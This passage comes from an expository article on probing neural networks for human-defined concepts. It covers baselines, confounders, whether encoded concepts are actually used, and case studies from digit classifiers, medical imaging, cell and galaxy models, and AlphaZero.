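They then divide the scores of all six concepts by the largest absolute value, so the results lie between −1 and 1. For example, if a concept has an R² of 0.8 and sensitivities with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, its score is 0.8 × 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.4. Another concept with the same R², a mean of −0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.03 scores −1.6. If 1.6 is the largest absolute value among the six, the two scores become 0.25 and −1.

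The published scores for contrast and texture correlation, calculated from 300 tissue patches, were 0.25 and −1. TCAV gave 0.75 and 0.1 for the same two concepts, so moving towards more contrast raised the tumour probability for three patches in four, and moving towards more correlation raised it for only one in ten. The strongest of the six concepts always gets 1 or −1, so the −1 doesn't mean a perfect negative relationship. Adding a stronger seventh concept would shrink the other six scores.

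Graziani and colleagues repeated the analysis 30 times and tested whether the scores differed from those of random directions. Area and the three texture measures differed significantly on both TCAV and Br. The Euler coefficient's TCAV score had a p-value of 0.01, right at the threshold for significance, but its Br score, which includes R² as a factor, was almost zero, with a p-value of 1.0. A researcher who used only TCAV, which counts signs, could therefore have reported a direction that doesn't represent the concept at all.

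The results support the claim that the network's output responds to directions from which the texture scores can be decoded. As in the two-unit example, such a direction can include units that only cancel the effect of another property, so the output may not be responding to texture itself. Graziani and colleagues consider the result consistent with the grading criteria, which treat abnormally dark nuclei as a warning sign. The match is rather loose, because an evenly dark nucleus has low contrast.

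Averaging creates a similar problem for size. Pathologists look for variation in size among the nuclei, but the area score is the average area, so a patch with three nuclei of areas 10, 40 and 70 gets the same score as a patch with three nuclei of area 40. The standard deviation of the areas would have been closer to the human concept and just as easy to compute from the outlines.

*In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) uses regression concept vectors to guide training. The aim is to stop a network from relying on misleading cues, such as a marker that appears only on images of diseased eyes. The method pastes small lesions from annotated images onto healthy ones and uses the proportion of pixels the lesions occupy as the concept score. During training, it penalises activations that are far from the concept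 directions.

Regression concept vectors significantly improved accuracy on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes when a misleading texture was removed from the test images, but on real retinal images, vectors fitted to yes-or-no examples worked best. Corbetta and colleagues suggest that for this purpose, a direction that separates images with the concept from those without it may be more useful than one that describes the concept. The pixel score might also measure severity poorly, because one large lesion can cover as many pixels as ten tiny ones, and a doctor may not consider them equivalent.

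### Recent probes of cells and galaxies

Biologists have for years computed hundreds of shape and texture measures from microscope images, so cells are a natural test case for probing on a larger scale. In *Same Encoder, Different Winner*, Treis, Moshkov and colleagues (2026) studied three networks on images of cells stained with fluorescent dyes. They averaged each network's output over all the cells in a well (a small chamber where the cells receive one treatment) and reduced it to 50 numbers. They then fitted a linear probe to predict about 1,400 measures of the kind the program CellProfiler computes, and tested it on an experimental batch not used for fitting.

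The probes predicted brightness and texture much better than shape. The median correlation between predicted and actual values ranged from 0.28 to 0.68 for brightness and texture, depending on the network and dataset, and from 0.02 to 0.34 for shape. A correlation of 0.34 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.12. The order was the same for all three networks and all three datasets.

The cause is still unknown. Treis and colleagues suggest the networks' architecture, the images used for their initial training, or the later training task, which rewarded them for telling treatments apart and might not have required shape. It also seems plausible that shape information was lost in the averaging or the reduction to 50 numbers. The shape measures could also be less reproducible from batch to batch, which would make them harder to predict because a network can't predict the noise in a score. The whole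 test assumes, as Treis and colleagues state, that these measures are an adequate proxy for the cell features people can interpret. They didn't test this assumption against biologists' judgements.

Astronomers have an advantage here because their target is often the physical quantity itself. In *What AstroPT knows about galaxies*, Duraphe, Kumar and colleagues (2026) probed a network trained on millions of galaxy images. Quantities almost directly visible in the pixels, such as brightness in one colour band, became decodable earlier in training and in shallower layers than quantities astronomers have to infer, such as the rate of star formation relative to a galaxy's mass. If digit networks behave similarly, a probe for total ink should succeed in earlier layers than one for slant, but this experiment didn't test digit networks.

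A probe for the size of galaxies ran into the same problem as total ink does for digits. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, had a measure of the light that reaches a small circular opening centred on the galaxy. That light can be faint because the whole galaxy is dim or because much of its light falls outside the opening. They separated the two by comparing it with the galaxy's total light:

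extent = −2.5 × log₁₀(light inside the opening / total light)

The extent score is 0.75 for a galaxy with half its light outside and 2.5 for one with 90% outside, regardless of brightness. Zhang and colleagues predicted redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance, from the output of AION-1, a network that receives images and brightness measurements. They probed the 12 attention heads in the network's first block, which are parallel units that combine information from different parts of the input. One head predicted extent with an R² of 0.767, compared with 0.643 for the next best, but switching it off had a negligible effect on the redshift predictions.

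Another experiment showed that the network does use extent. Zhang and colleagues replaced every galaxy image with a compact blob of the same brightness, and the R² for redshift fell from 0.931 to 0.556, much worse than the 0.869 achieved without any image. The replacement did the most harm for the most extended galaxies, which look least like a compact blob. R² was 0.309 for the most extended fifth and 0.671 for the most compact fifth. Removing the best head changes little because several heads carry the information about extent.

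Dust showed the opposite pattern. Probes could only weakly decode a galaxy's dust content from any layer, but most of the improvement that images bring to redshift predictions depended on a single head, especially for the dustiest galaxies. Zhang and colleagues tested several known astrophysical calculations, but none explained what that head computes.

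## When a probe predicts the score for the wrong reason

Some computed scores are such simple functions of the pixels that a linear probe can calculate them from the raw image. The probe will then also succeed on a layer that passes the pixels on almost unchanged, even if the network has learned nothing. Human labels rarely cause this problem, since no weighted sum of pixels comes close to matching a person's answer to "Is there a dog in this picture?" When a score is too complicated for a weighted sum of pixels, a probe can still predict it from something merely correlated with the concept, such as the class of the digit.

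### How close each score is to a weighted sum of pixels

Total ink, taken as the sum of the grey values, is the extreme case:

ink = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇₈₄

The sum of the pixel values is already a linear probe on the raw image, with every weight equal to 1 and a constant of 0, so it predicts the score with an R² of exactly 1.

This still happens when a layer mixes the pixels, as long as the mixing loses no information. Suppose an image has only two pixels and a layer computes z₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The ink is x₁ + x₂ = (2z₁ + z₂)/3, so a probe with weights 2/3 and 1/3 again has an R² of 1. Almost any other weights in the layer, including random ones, would also let a probe recover the ink exactly.

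Slant, scored as arctan(−S12/S22), is a less obvious case. Both moments depend on each pixel's distance from the digit's centre of mass. For a given pixel, that distance would vary between images if digits could sit anywhere in the frame, but the makers of MNIST centred every digit by its centre of mass. In the reconstruction by Yadav and Bottou, this step moves the digit by a whole number of pixels, so the centre ends up within about half a pixel of one fixed point. For any given pixel, the factor (i − ī)(j − j̄) in S12 is therefore nearly the same in every image, as is the corresponding factor in S22. Both moments are thus weighted sums of the pixels with nearly fixed weights.

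Computing the moments about a fixed point that is dx columns and dy rows from the true centre adds N·dx·dy to S12 and N·dy² to S22, where N is the total ink. If dx and dy are at most half a pixel, neither addition exceeds 0.25N. For an upright stroke 20 pixels tall, S22 is about 33N, so the slant changes by at most about 0.4°. Thresholding the image before computing the moments adds another small departure from linearity.

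A linear probe can compute S12 and S22, but not their ratio. If we double the width of the five-pixel stroke from the earlier slant example, S12 goes from −6 to −12 and S22 from 10 to 20. The slant is still 31°, but a probe that relies on S12 alone predicts twice as much slant for the thicker stroke. A probe on raw MNIST pixels should therefore predict slant well but not perfectly, and do worst on unusually thin or thick digits.

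No weighted sum of pixels can equal thickness. Three images, each with one vertical line a pixel wide, are enough to show this. Lines A and B are in neighbouring columns, and line C is far from both. Drawn in the same image, A and B make one line two pixels wide, while A and C remain two lines one pixel wide. A linear probe adds up the contributions of the pixels and a constant b. If it correctly gives 1 for each single line, it must give 2 − b for both pairs, but the correct thickness is 2 for A and B and 1 for A and C.

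Castro and colleagues trained four kinds of model to predict thickness directly from the image, using a mixture of plain, thinned and thickened digits.

| Model | Root-mean-square error in thickness |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (averages the most similar training images) | 0.467 |
| Support vector machine | 0.365 |
| Fully connected network | 0.348 |
| Convolutional network | 0.279 |

They attribute the convolutional network's lead to its use of local geometry, whereas the other three methods rely on the image as a whole. The errors are presumably in original pixels, and even the largest is small relative to the spread of thicknesses in data like this. If the thinned, plain and thickened digits had thicknesses of exactly 0.9, 3 and 6 pixels, the standard deviation would be about 2.1, giving an R² of 0.95 for the nearest-neighbour method and 0.98 for the convolutional network. So a method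 that only matches similar images, without representing strokes, can get an R² that would be a good result in most probing studies.

### What to compare a probe with

The obvious baseline is the same probe fitted to the raw pixels. A layer can't contain more information about thickness than the image it is computed from, but it can make that information easier for a linear model to use. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) makes this point about class labels. The gap between the layer's R² and the R² of the pixel probe measures the improvement. For total ink, the pixel probe already has an R² of 1, so no layer can do better, and total ink can't be used to show that a network has learned anything.

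The network's architecture can also cause the gap, so the probe needs a second baseline, a network with the same architecture but random weights. Alain and Bengio fitted probes for digit class to an untrained convolutional MNIST network. The test error still fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, and most of the improvement came at the first step that sets negative values to zero.

Random layers help because each unit computes some arbitrary non-linear function of the image, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth target. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove that d random units are enough if

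d ≥ k·K²·C² / (ε·δ)

Here k is the number of targets, K is the largest output of a unit, C grows with the complexity of the target, ε is the mean squared error we accept, and δ is the probability that a random draw of weights fails to achieve that error. With one target, K = C = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2,000 units. This is a guarantee, and fewer units are often enough. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, untrained networks about 100 units wide already had an R² close to 1.

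Results from real vision models are less extreme. Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with four people and two animals, then probed DINOv3, a large model trained on images without labels, for their positions. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained copy. But the probe penalised large weights, which it needed for the untrained copy because that copy's activations varied so little. When the penalty was tuned for the untrained copy, its R² doubled to 0.66. Skipping this tuning will overstate what the network has learned. On the simple shapes of dSprites, R² was 0.42 for the trained model and 0.16 for the untrained one.

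In some cases training adds almost nothing to a probe's score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that builds molecules for properties such as weight and drug-likeness. For every property, the untrained network's score was within 0.036 of the trained one's, and for drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Training had clearly worked, since only the trained network could build good molecules, but the probes didn't measure what it had learned.

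Finding the same concept in several networks does little to show that a probe predicts the score for the right reason. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared the structure shared by trained vision models with that produced by noise, pixels and untrained networks. Untrained networks seem to share some structure only because they process the same images, although this structure differs strongly from what trained models share.

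The remaining baseline keeps the activations but shuffles the scores, so each image gets another image's score. With 128 activations and 400 training images, a least-squares probe will explain about a third of the variance in the shuffled scores on the training images (128/399). On new images its R² should be below zero, roughly −0.5 if the activations are normally distributed. If it is clearly above zero, something is wrong with the experiment, such as copies of the same image in both the training and test sets.

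*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) used all three baselines on a network trained on whole numbers. Probes perfectly decoded the remainder of a number n after division by 16 from both the network's input digits and an untrained encoder, so decoding it from the trained network doesn't show that the network learned it. The leading digit of T(n), a number derived from n by arithmetic, was harder to decode. Probes reached an accuracy of 0.607 from the input and 0.852 from the untrained encoder, and the trained encoder exceeded both early in training. Probes fitted to random labels stayed at chance throughout.

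For digits, the combinations might look like this (the R² values are invented):

| Score | Raw pixels | Untrained network | Trained network | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ink | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | The layer has kept most of what the pixels contain |
| Thickness | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.89 | The architecture makes thickness easier to decode, and training adds little |
| Thickness | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.97 | Training has made thickness easier to decode |
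| Slant | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Training has removed slant from the layer, or encoded it non-linearly |

The result in the last row would be at least as interesting as a success. Discarding slant can help a network recognise digits, but a researcher who looked only at the 0.30 might conclude that the network had weakly learned slant.

### Reading the digit instead of the score

If a probe beats the baselines, training made the score easier to predict, but the trained layer may encode something correlated with the score instead of the score itself. In a network trained to recognise digits, the obvious candidate is the digit's class, because a 1 is much narrower than other digits and has a shorter stroke.

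Suppose half the images are 1s with an average width of 4 pixels and half are 0s with an average width of 14, and widths vary within each class with a standard deviation of 2. The variance between the classes is 25 and the variance within them is 4. A probe that uses only the class predicts 4 for every 1 and 14 for every 0, and its R² is 25/29, or 0.86. A probe that also accounts for half the variance within each class has an R² of 27/29, or 0.93. The two R² values are close, even though the first probe predicts the same width for a wide 0 and a narrow one.

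The remedy is to compute R² within each class, comparing every score with the mean of its own class:

within-class R² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄ₖ)²

where c̄ₖ is the mean score of class k. The two probes now get 0 and 0.5. If a probe's predictions are consistently too high for one class, its R² there can be negative even though it ranks the digits correctly, so it is worth reporting the correlation within each class too.

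A low value can also mean that the score hardly varies within the class, as with height in most of MNIST. The score can measure different things in different classes. For example, a 1 is often a single stroke, so its width is nearly the same as its thickness, and a width probe that works only on 1s may be detecting thickness.

Besides class, a thickness probe may respond to other confounders, such as total ink. To check, a researcher can test it on large thin digits and small thick ones that have about the same ink. The researcher can also halve the brightness of every pixel, which halves the ink but leaves the thickness score unchanged, because the score's threshold adapts to each image. If the probe's prediction falls, it depends on brightness as well as thickness.

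### Probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured in *Probing the Probes* how well a probe can do using confounders alone. They tested 148 kinds of object in photographs, using ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. For "horse", they first fitted an ordinary probe to 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without. They then ran it on more photographs without horses until it had misclassified 50 of them as containing one. Finally, they fitted a second "horse" probe to tell these 50 mistakes from the original 50 photographs without horses, so none of its training photographs contained a horse.

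On new photographs, half of which showed the concept, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the probes without examples 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also had similar concept vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

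The probes are similar partly because the second was trained on images selected using the first. Some of the features they share also belong to horses themselves, rather than just appearing alongside them. If the mistakes included cows, for example, the second probe could have learned to detect legs and hides, which horses also have. But the 74% accuracy is hard to dismiss, since a researcher who got that figure for "horse" would normally take it as evidence that the network represents horses.

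Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with random ones, which reduced the accuracy of ordinary probes from 82.9% to 55.1%. Some of that fall may be because cut-out objects look odd on random backgrounds. But the accuracy of probes fitted to outlines of the objects fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%, so the activations still contained some information about the objects that the ordinary probes hadn't used. The ordinary probes were still partly right, since moving the activations along their vector for "dog" raised the network's probabilities for dog breeds about 70% of the time, where an irrelevant direction would give about 50%.

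MNIST digits have plain black backgrounds, so this confounder can't arise, but the lesson about test images still applies. If thick digits have the most ink in both the training and test sets, a probe that detects ink instead of thickness will predict the thickness score well on both.

### Encoded but not used

Even if a probe passes all of these checks and really does predict thickness, the network may not use thickness. A digit classifier should give the same answer for a thin 3 and a thick 3, so several of its layers might encode thickness even though its output doesn't depend on it. In the simplest case, one unit of the last hidden layer equals the thickness, and that unit has a weight of zero for every output. The probe then has an R² of 1, even though thickness has no effect on the answer.

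A probe can also decode a concept perfectly when the concept accounts for very little of a layer's variance. If one of 100 unrelated units with equal variance encodes thickness, a probe can read thickness exactly, even though it accounts for only 1% of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues measured this share for the positions in their drawn scenes and found 18% for the trained DINOv3 and 2% for the untrained copy. From the smallest to the largest of the three DINOv3 models they tested, R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the share fell from 25.7% to 16.9%.

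Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose dividing up a layer's variance among all the concepts at once. They include the outcome the network was trained to predict, which for digits would be the class. The method, ICON, has two stages:

1. Find the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of activations with the largest covariance. Subtract what each sum accounts for, and repeat on what is left until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
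2. For each weighted sum of activations, add the concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the concept that has the largest weight. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained.

Adding up the credits gives each concept's share of the layer, and the remainder is the share that no concept explains.

For example, suppose a weighted sum of activations encodes exactly whether the digit is a 1, and width has a correlation of −0.8 with being a 1. Class alone explains 100% of the variance, and width alone explains 64%. ICON starts with class, which has the larger weight, and leaves nothing for width. If it had started with width, width would have got 64% and class 36%. The data don't determine how to divide variance that two concepts share, and Rane and colleagues present their order as a convention that keeps false alarms down. When two concepts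 have almost equal weights, a small change in the data could shift the shared part from one to the other.

The researchers tested ICON on simulated pictures for which they knew the correct answer. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the picture, 60 merely correlated with one of those 15, and 25 did neither. They trained 90 networks, gave each method 30 of the concepts and 500 pictures, and compared the shares it reported with the true ones. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, if the true shares are 0.7, 0.3 and 0 and the reported shares are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the error is 0.3.

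| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON does clearly better inside the network, although its error of 0.34 means it still misplaces about a third of the importance. At the output, an ordinary regression does slightly better. The comparison is also a little unfair to probes, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, because probe scores were never meant as shares of variance. The methods' treatment of irrelevant concepts is more informative. When the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes gave to the irrelevant one grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 under ICON.

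In the next test, Rane and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin conditions, after removing every picture that showed the dark ring of a microscope lens. They then pasted such a ring into the test images, mostly to test the effect of making it more common among melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. As the correlation between ring and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe's score for the ring also rose, reaching 12% of the total over 18 concepts and classes. ICON's score for the ring was less than 1% in the last two layers every time.

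The problem is the same as with width and 1s. The last layers encode melanoma, and in the most extreme test set, the presence of melanoma accounts for 88% (0.94²) of the variance in whether an image has a ring. A probe can therefore predict the ring even if the layer contains no trace of it. The ring is decodable from these images, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the classifier relies on it. The ring's true importance of zero is also an assumption, since an unfamiliar ring might still disturb the output. ICON itself detected the ring in the early layers.

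ICON also responded when a network did use a concept. In classifiers trained with the ring on up to 90% of melanomas, the share of the output that ICON attributed to the ring, relative to the other concepts, rose from about zero to 43%. In another experiment, a network predicted from brain scans whether people were binge drinkers, with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while a probe also pointed to body mass index and other health measures. Rane and colleagues then retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were no longer correlated, and accuracy dropped to 53.3%, close to chance.

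However, ICON detects only linear encoding, and in the skin classifiers about 80% or more of the variance in every hidden layer remained unexplained. It also relies on correlations, and Rane and colleagues recommend following it up with targeted tests.

### Thickening a digit and watching the output

The targeted test is straightforward with digits because we can change the image. We thicken a digit's strokes by dilation, run both versions through the network, and compare the outputs. If the thickness score rises from 3.0 to 3.8 pixels and the network's probability for "8" falls from 0.90 to 0.84, the effect is −0.06/0.8, or −0.075 per pixel of thickness. Averaging over many digits of each class gives an estimate of how much thickness affects the output. Regression concept vectors are used to calculate a similar effect without changing the image.

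Raising a stroke's thickness also changes its length, brightness or ink, because ink is roughly length times thickness times brightness. For example, widening a bar 3 pixels wide and 20 tall by half a pixel on every side makes it 4 wide and 21 tall. Shrinking it back to a height of 20 leaves it about 3.8 wide, with 76 units of ink instead of the original 60. Dimming the bar to 79% of its brightness brings the ink back to 60, but then the brightness has changed.

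The researcher should test the thickened digits both with and without the dimming. If the output changes by about the same amount in both cases, ink is unlikely to be the reason. The researcher should also drop any digit in which the thickening closes a loop, and measure all five scores again after the edit to see which ones changed. A comparison edit that alters about as many pixels but leaves thickness alone, such as shifting the digit slightly, also helps.

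The thickening test is harder to interpret if the edit takes the digit outside the range of the training images. The output may then change because the image is strange, even if the network makes no use of thickness among normal digits. Castro and colleagues trained four models on ordinary MNIST and tested them on digits with swellings or breaks in the strokes, which people can still read easily. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points for nearest neighbours, 4.9 for a support vector machine, 7.2 for a fully connected network and 5.4 for a convolutional one. The classifier they trained only on thin digits also became markedly less certain on strokes thicker than about 5 pixels. Small edits that keep the digit within the usual range avoid this problem.

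If the output doesn't change, the simplest explanation is that the network ignores thickness, but the test may also have missed an effect. A probability of 0.999 may barely change even when the raw outputs do, so it is better to compare the raw outputs before the network converts them to probabilities. Opposite effects can also cancel within one digit, if extra ink pushes the output one way and extra thickness the other, or across digits when the results are averaged. Even if none of 400 thickened digits gets a new label, the true rate of label changes could be as high as about 0.75% (3/400, with 95% confidence).

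A network may also measure thickness and correct for it in order to recognise thick and thin digits equally well. Thickening the image would then leave the output unchanged because the network uses thickness. Changing the activations along the direction in which thickness alters them, while keeping the image fixed, can test for this. A network that doesn't use thickness will give the same output, but one that corrects for it will correct for a change in thickness that isn't in the image, so its output should shift.

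## What is missed when the experimenter defines the concepts

Before fitting a probe, a researcher has to decide which concept to look for. This invites an objection with three premises:

1. A probe gives information only about the concepts on the researcher's list.
2. Researchers mostly list concepts that are easy to name and to compute.
3. When the probes fit well, people conclude that the network shares our concepts.

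If all three premises are true, a network could recognise digits mainly by properties that nobody has named, and a researcher who tested it for size, thickness and slant might still conclude that it represents digits much as we do. Chess is a good place to test the premises because players have named many concepts and programmers have turned many of them into formulas.

### What probes found in AlphaZero

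DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. To find out whether it had still arrived at human concepts, McGrath and colleagues took a ready-made list from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that rates positions using public, hand-written functions for things like material, mobility and king safety. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether the position contains a fork (one piece attacking two others) or a pin (a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one).

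They computed the concepts for positions from 100,000 human games. They fitted a linear probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of its training. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they used a penalty that sets most of a probe's weights to zero. For comparison, they fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

R² for Stockfish's total score exceeded 0.75 by the tenth layer after 64,000 of the network's million training steps. Many other concepts were easier to decode from the activations than from the board, but a few scored close to zero in every layer. Concepts that scored poorly disproportionately involved pawns, perhaps because the penalty lowers scores for concepts that depend on many pieces at once. The failures make the successes more convincing. AlphaZero's training didn't reward human-like play, so the probes could have failed for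 most of the concepts.

### Errors that point beyond the list

A probe for Stockfish's score predicts only that score, but its errors can reveal other patterns. McGrath and colleagues looked at the about 15 positions with the largest errors, the worst 0.05% of 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe rated the position better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

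The paper attributes this to how the two programs search. Stockfish looks further ahead while pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring formula doesn't have to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network does have to account for the threat. The probe apparently picked up the threat from the activations, although the score it was fitted to leaves it out.

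This was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried, and they didn't tune the cut-off for what counted as a large error, so they hadn't hunted for a pattern. But any chess player recognises a queen that can be taken, and "can capture the queen" was already on their list of concepts. A pattern without a name would be much harder to spot in 15 positions. They also expect such cases to be exceptions, and most large errors to come from a failure of the probe.

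The same inspection takes a few minutes with digits. A researcher can sort the test images by a thickness probe's error and look at the worst fifty. If most are 8s with filled-in loops, the thickness formula and the layer probably treat filled loops differently, which is worth following up. So the first premise is a little too strong, although someone still has to recognise what the errors have in common.

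### What ends up on the list

Convenience affects which concepts researchers test. Stockfish's functions suited McGrath and colleagues because a program could apply them to any number of positions. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues observe in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) that researchers working with photographs have chosen datasets almost entirely by whether they have concept labels.

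This does more harm in some subjects than in others. Stockfish's programmers presumably kept the functions that helped the engine win, so its list at least contains things that matter in chess. The digit scores suit a classifier less well. Size, thickness and slant mostly describe how somebody wrote a digit, so a researcher who probes a digit classifier for them is testing for properties that it should largely ignore. None of the five scores that Castro and colleagues compute measures whether a digit's loops close, which distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

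A longer list of concepts would help, but people have trouble using a very long one. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and asked them to mark which concepts appeared in photographs. Those given 8 concepts to check recognised 72% of the ones present, while those given 32 recognised 57%. When asked to choose the length of an explanation, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64, but some existing methods use more than a thousand.

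Concepts that are easy for us to name can also be hard for a network to learn. One method explained the class "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the activations of a similar network and found that all five objects were harder to recognise than a bathroom, though toilets were only slightly harder. This makes it doubtful that the network first detects the objects and then uses them to classify the room.

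### From a good fit to a shared concept

McGrath and colleagues do not treat any R² value between 0 and 1 as the point at which a concept definitely becomes present. They also call their choice of ground truth arbitrary, since another engine or another version of Stockfish would have given different scores, and no grandmaster judges positions exactly as Stockfish does.

They also admit that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from its confounder. Testing on new positions doesn't help if the confounder accompanies the concept there too, which is how probes that never saw a horse could still "detect" horses. Changing the position is also difficult, much more so than thickening a digit. If a queen is shielding its king from check, a researcher can't move the queen out of danger without putting the king in check, which changes two concepts.

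Whether a network seems to share our concepts can also depend on which layer the experimenter probes. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. For some concepts in AlphaZero, including threats, probe accuracy also peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or re-encodes it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

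Even if probes could decode every concept on McGrath and colleagues' list, the conclusion drawn from the third premise would remain unsupported. We would know that AlphaZero encodes those concepts, but not how much else it encodes or whether its best moves depend on concepts outside the list.

### The same network with different labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the labelled images. They analysed one network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The concepts that best predicted the network's answer "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

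Another method labels each unit with the concept that activates it most. Of 123 units, 60 got very different labels when the method used ADE20k than when it used Pascal. One unit was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. For 32 concepts that both datasets label, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, even though each vector detected its concept well in its own dataset. Part of this difference may be noise, because two probes fitted to different samples of the same dataset would also differ somewhat.

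Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the different make-up of the datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. This can happen even when a formula computes every score, as a hypothetical digit network with two units shows. The first unit equals thickness plus random noise, and the second equals brightness. Thickness, noise and brightness each have a variance of 1. We fit one thickness probe to images in which thickness and brightness are unrelated, and another to images in which they correlate at 0.8.

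| | Fitted where unrelated | Fitted where correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the two units | 0.50 and 0 | 0.26 and 0.59 |
| R² on new images of the same kind | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| R² on images of the other kind | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The network and the formula are the same in both columns, yet the two concept vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.41. The second probe looks better until we test it on the other images, because it relies mainly on brightness. A formula therefore solves only part of the problem that Ramaswamy and colleagues found. It lets researchers score any set of images in the same way, but the choice of images still affects the probe. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images that resemble the network's training data. It also makes sense to fit the probe on two differently composed sets and test each version on the other set.

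### Choosing after seeing the results

The researcher makes several other choices that affect the result. For "size", they might choose among four formulas, three ink thresholds, ten layers and two kinds of probe, which makes 240 combinations. Anyone who tries them all and reports only the best result will overstate what the network encodes.

Part of the overstatement comes from luck. With 100 test images, a useless probe's predictions will correlate with the score at around zero, give or take 0.1. The best of 240 independent attempts would typically reach about 0.28. The real combinations overlap, so the effect is smaller. With MNIST's 10,000 test images, even the best of 240 independent attempts would reach only about 0.03. Luck is mainly a problem when people supply the labels and there are only a few hundred of them.

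More images solve only part of the problem, because different combinations of choices give different results even in a very large sample. Suppose a probe's output and stroke thickness are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. The probe classifies 67% of the digits correctly if the researcher labels the thicker half "thick", but 84% if the researcher compares only the thickest tenth with the thinnest tenth. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reports only the second makes the probe look much better.

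Experimenters have the same freedom when they use methods that discover concepts automatically. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), point out that earlier papers set the number of concepts arbitrarily, at 10 in one case and 25 in others, and that each new method came with a new measure of its success. They tested one of these measures on an explanation that was exactly right and on one made of random directions and weights. By this measure, the correct explanation reproduced 9% of the network's answers and the random one 98%.

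Before looking at any test results, a researcher can write down the formula, cut-off, layer and type of probe, along with the R² that would count as success. Medical researchers and psychologists call this preregistration. It stops the researcher from picking whichever combination gives the most flattering result, and it shows readers which findings were planned. It doesn't fix a formula that measures the wrong thing, which is a problem of construct validity, or supply concepts missing from the researcher's list.

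Unplanned findings are still useful. McGrath and colleagues could not have preregistered the pattern of capturable queens because they didn't know about it, so a finding like that needs a second test on new positions. They made it harder to select favorable results by publishing results for every concept across all layers and training stages, and by repeating the analysis on a second training run. A digit study could also report its results in full by showing all 240 values of R² in one chart.

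### Finding features first and naming them later

Probing only for listed concepts risks overlooking everything else, so McGrath and colleagues also tried working without a list. They split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns, without using any labels. Some patterns made sense, such as one that counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

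In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) returned to AlphaZero to look for concepts that people might not have. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected, and searched for directions in its activations that separate the two. They kept only directions that they could teach to another network and that carried information missing from human games.

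Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster solved some chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. This suggests that some of what AlphaZero encodes is new to top players but still learnable, which no probe for a listed concept could have shown. The evidence is thin because AlphaZero's own moves served as the correct answers and the researchers describe no control group. The grandmasters may have improved through practice, or by learning to recognize the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play.

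Most recent work uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of features:

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

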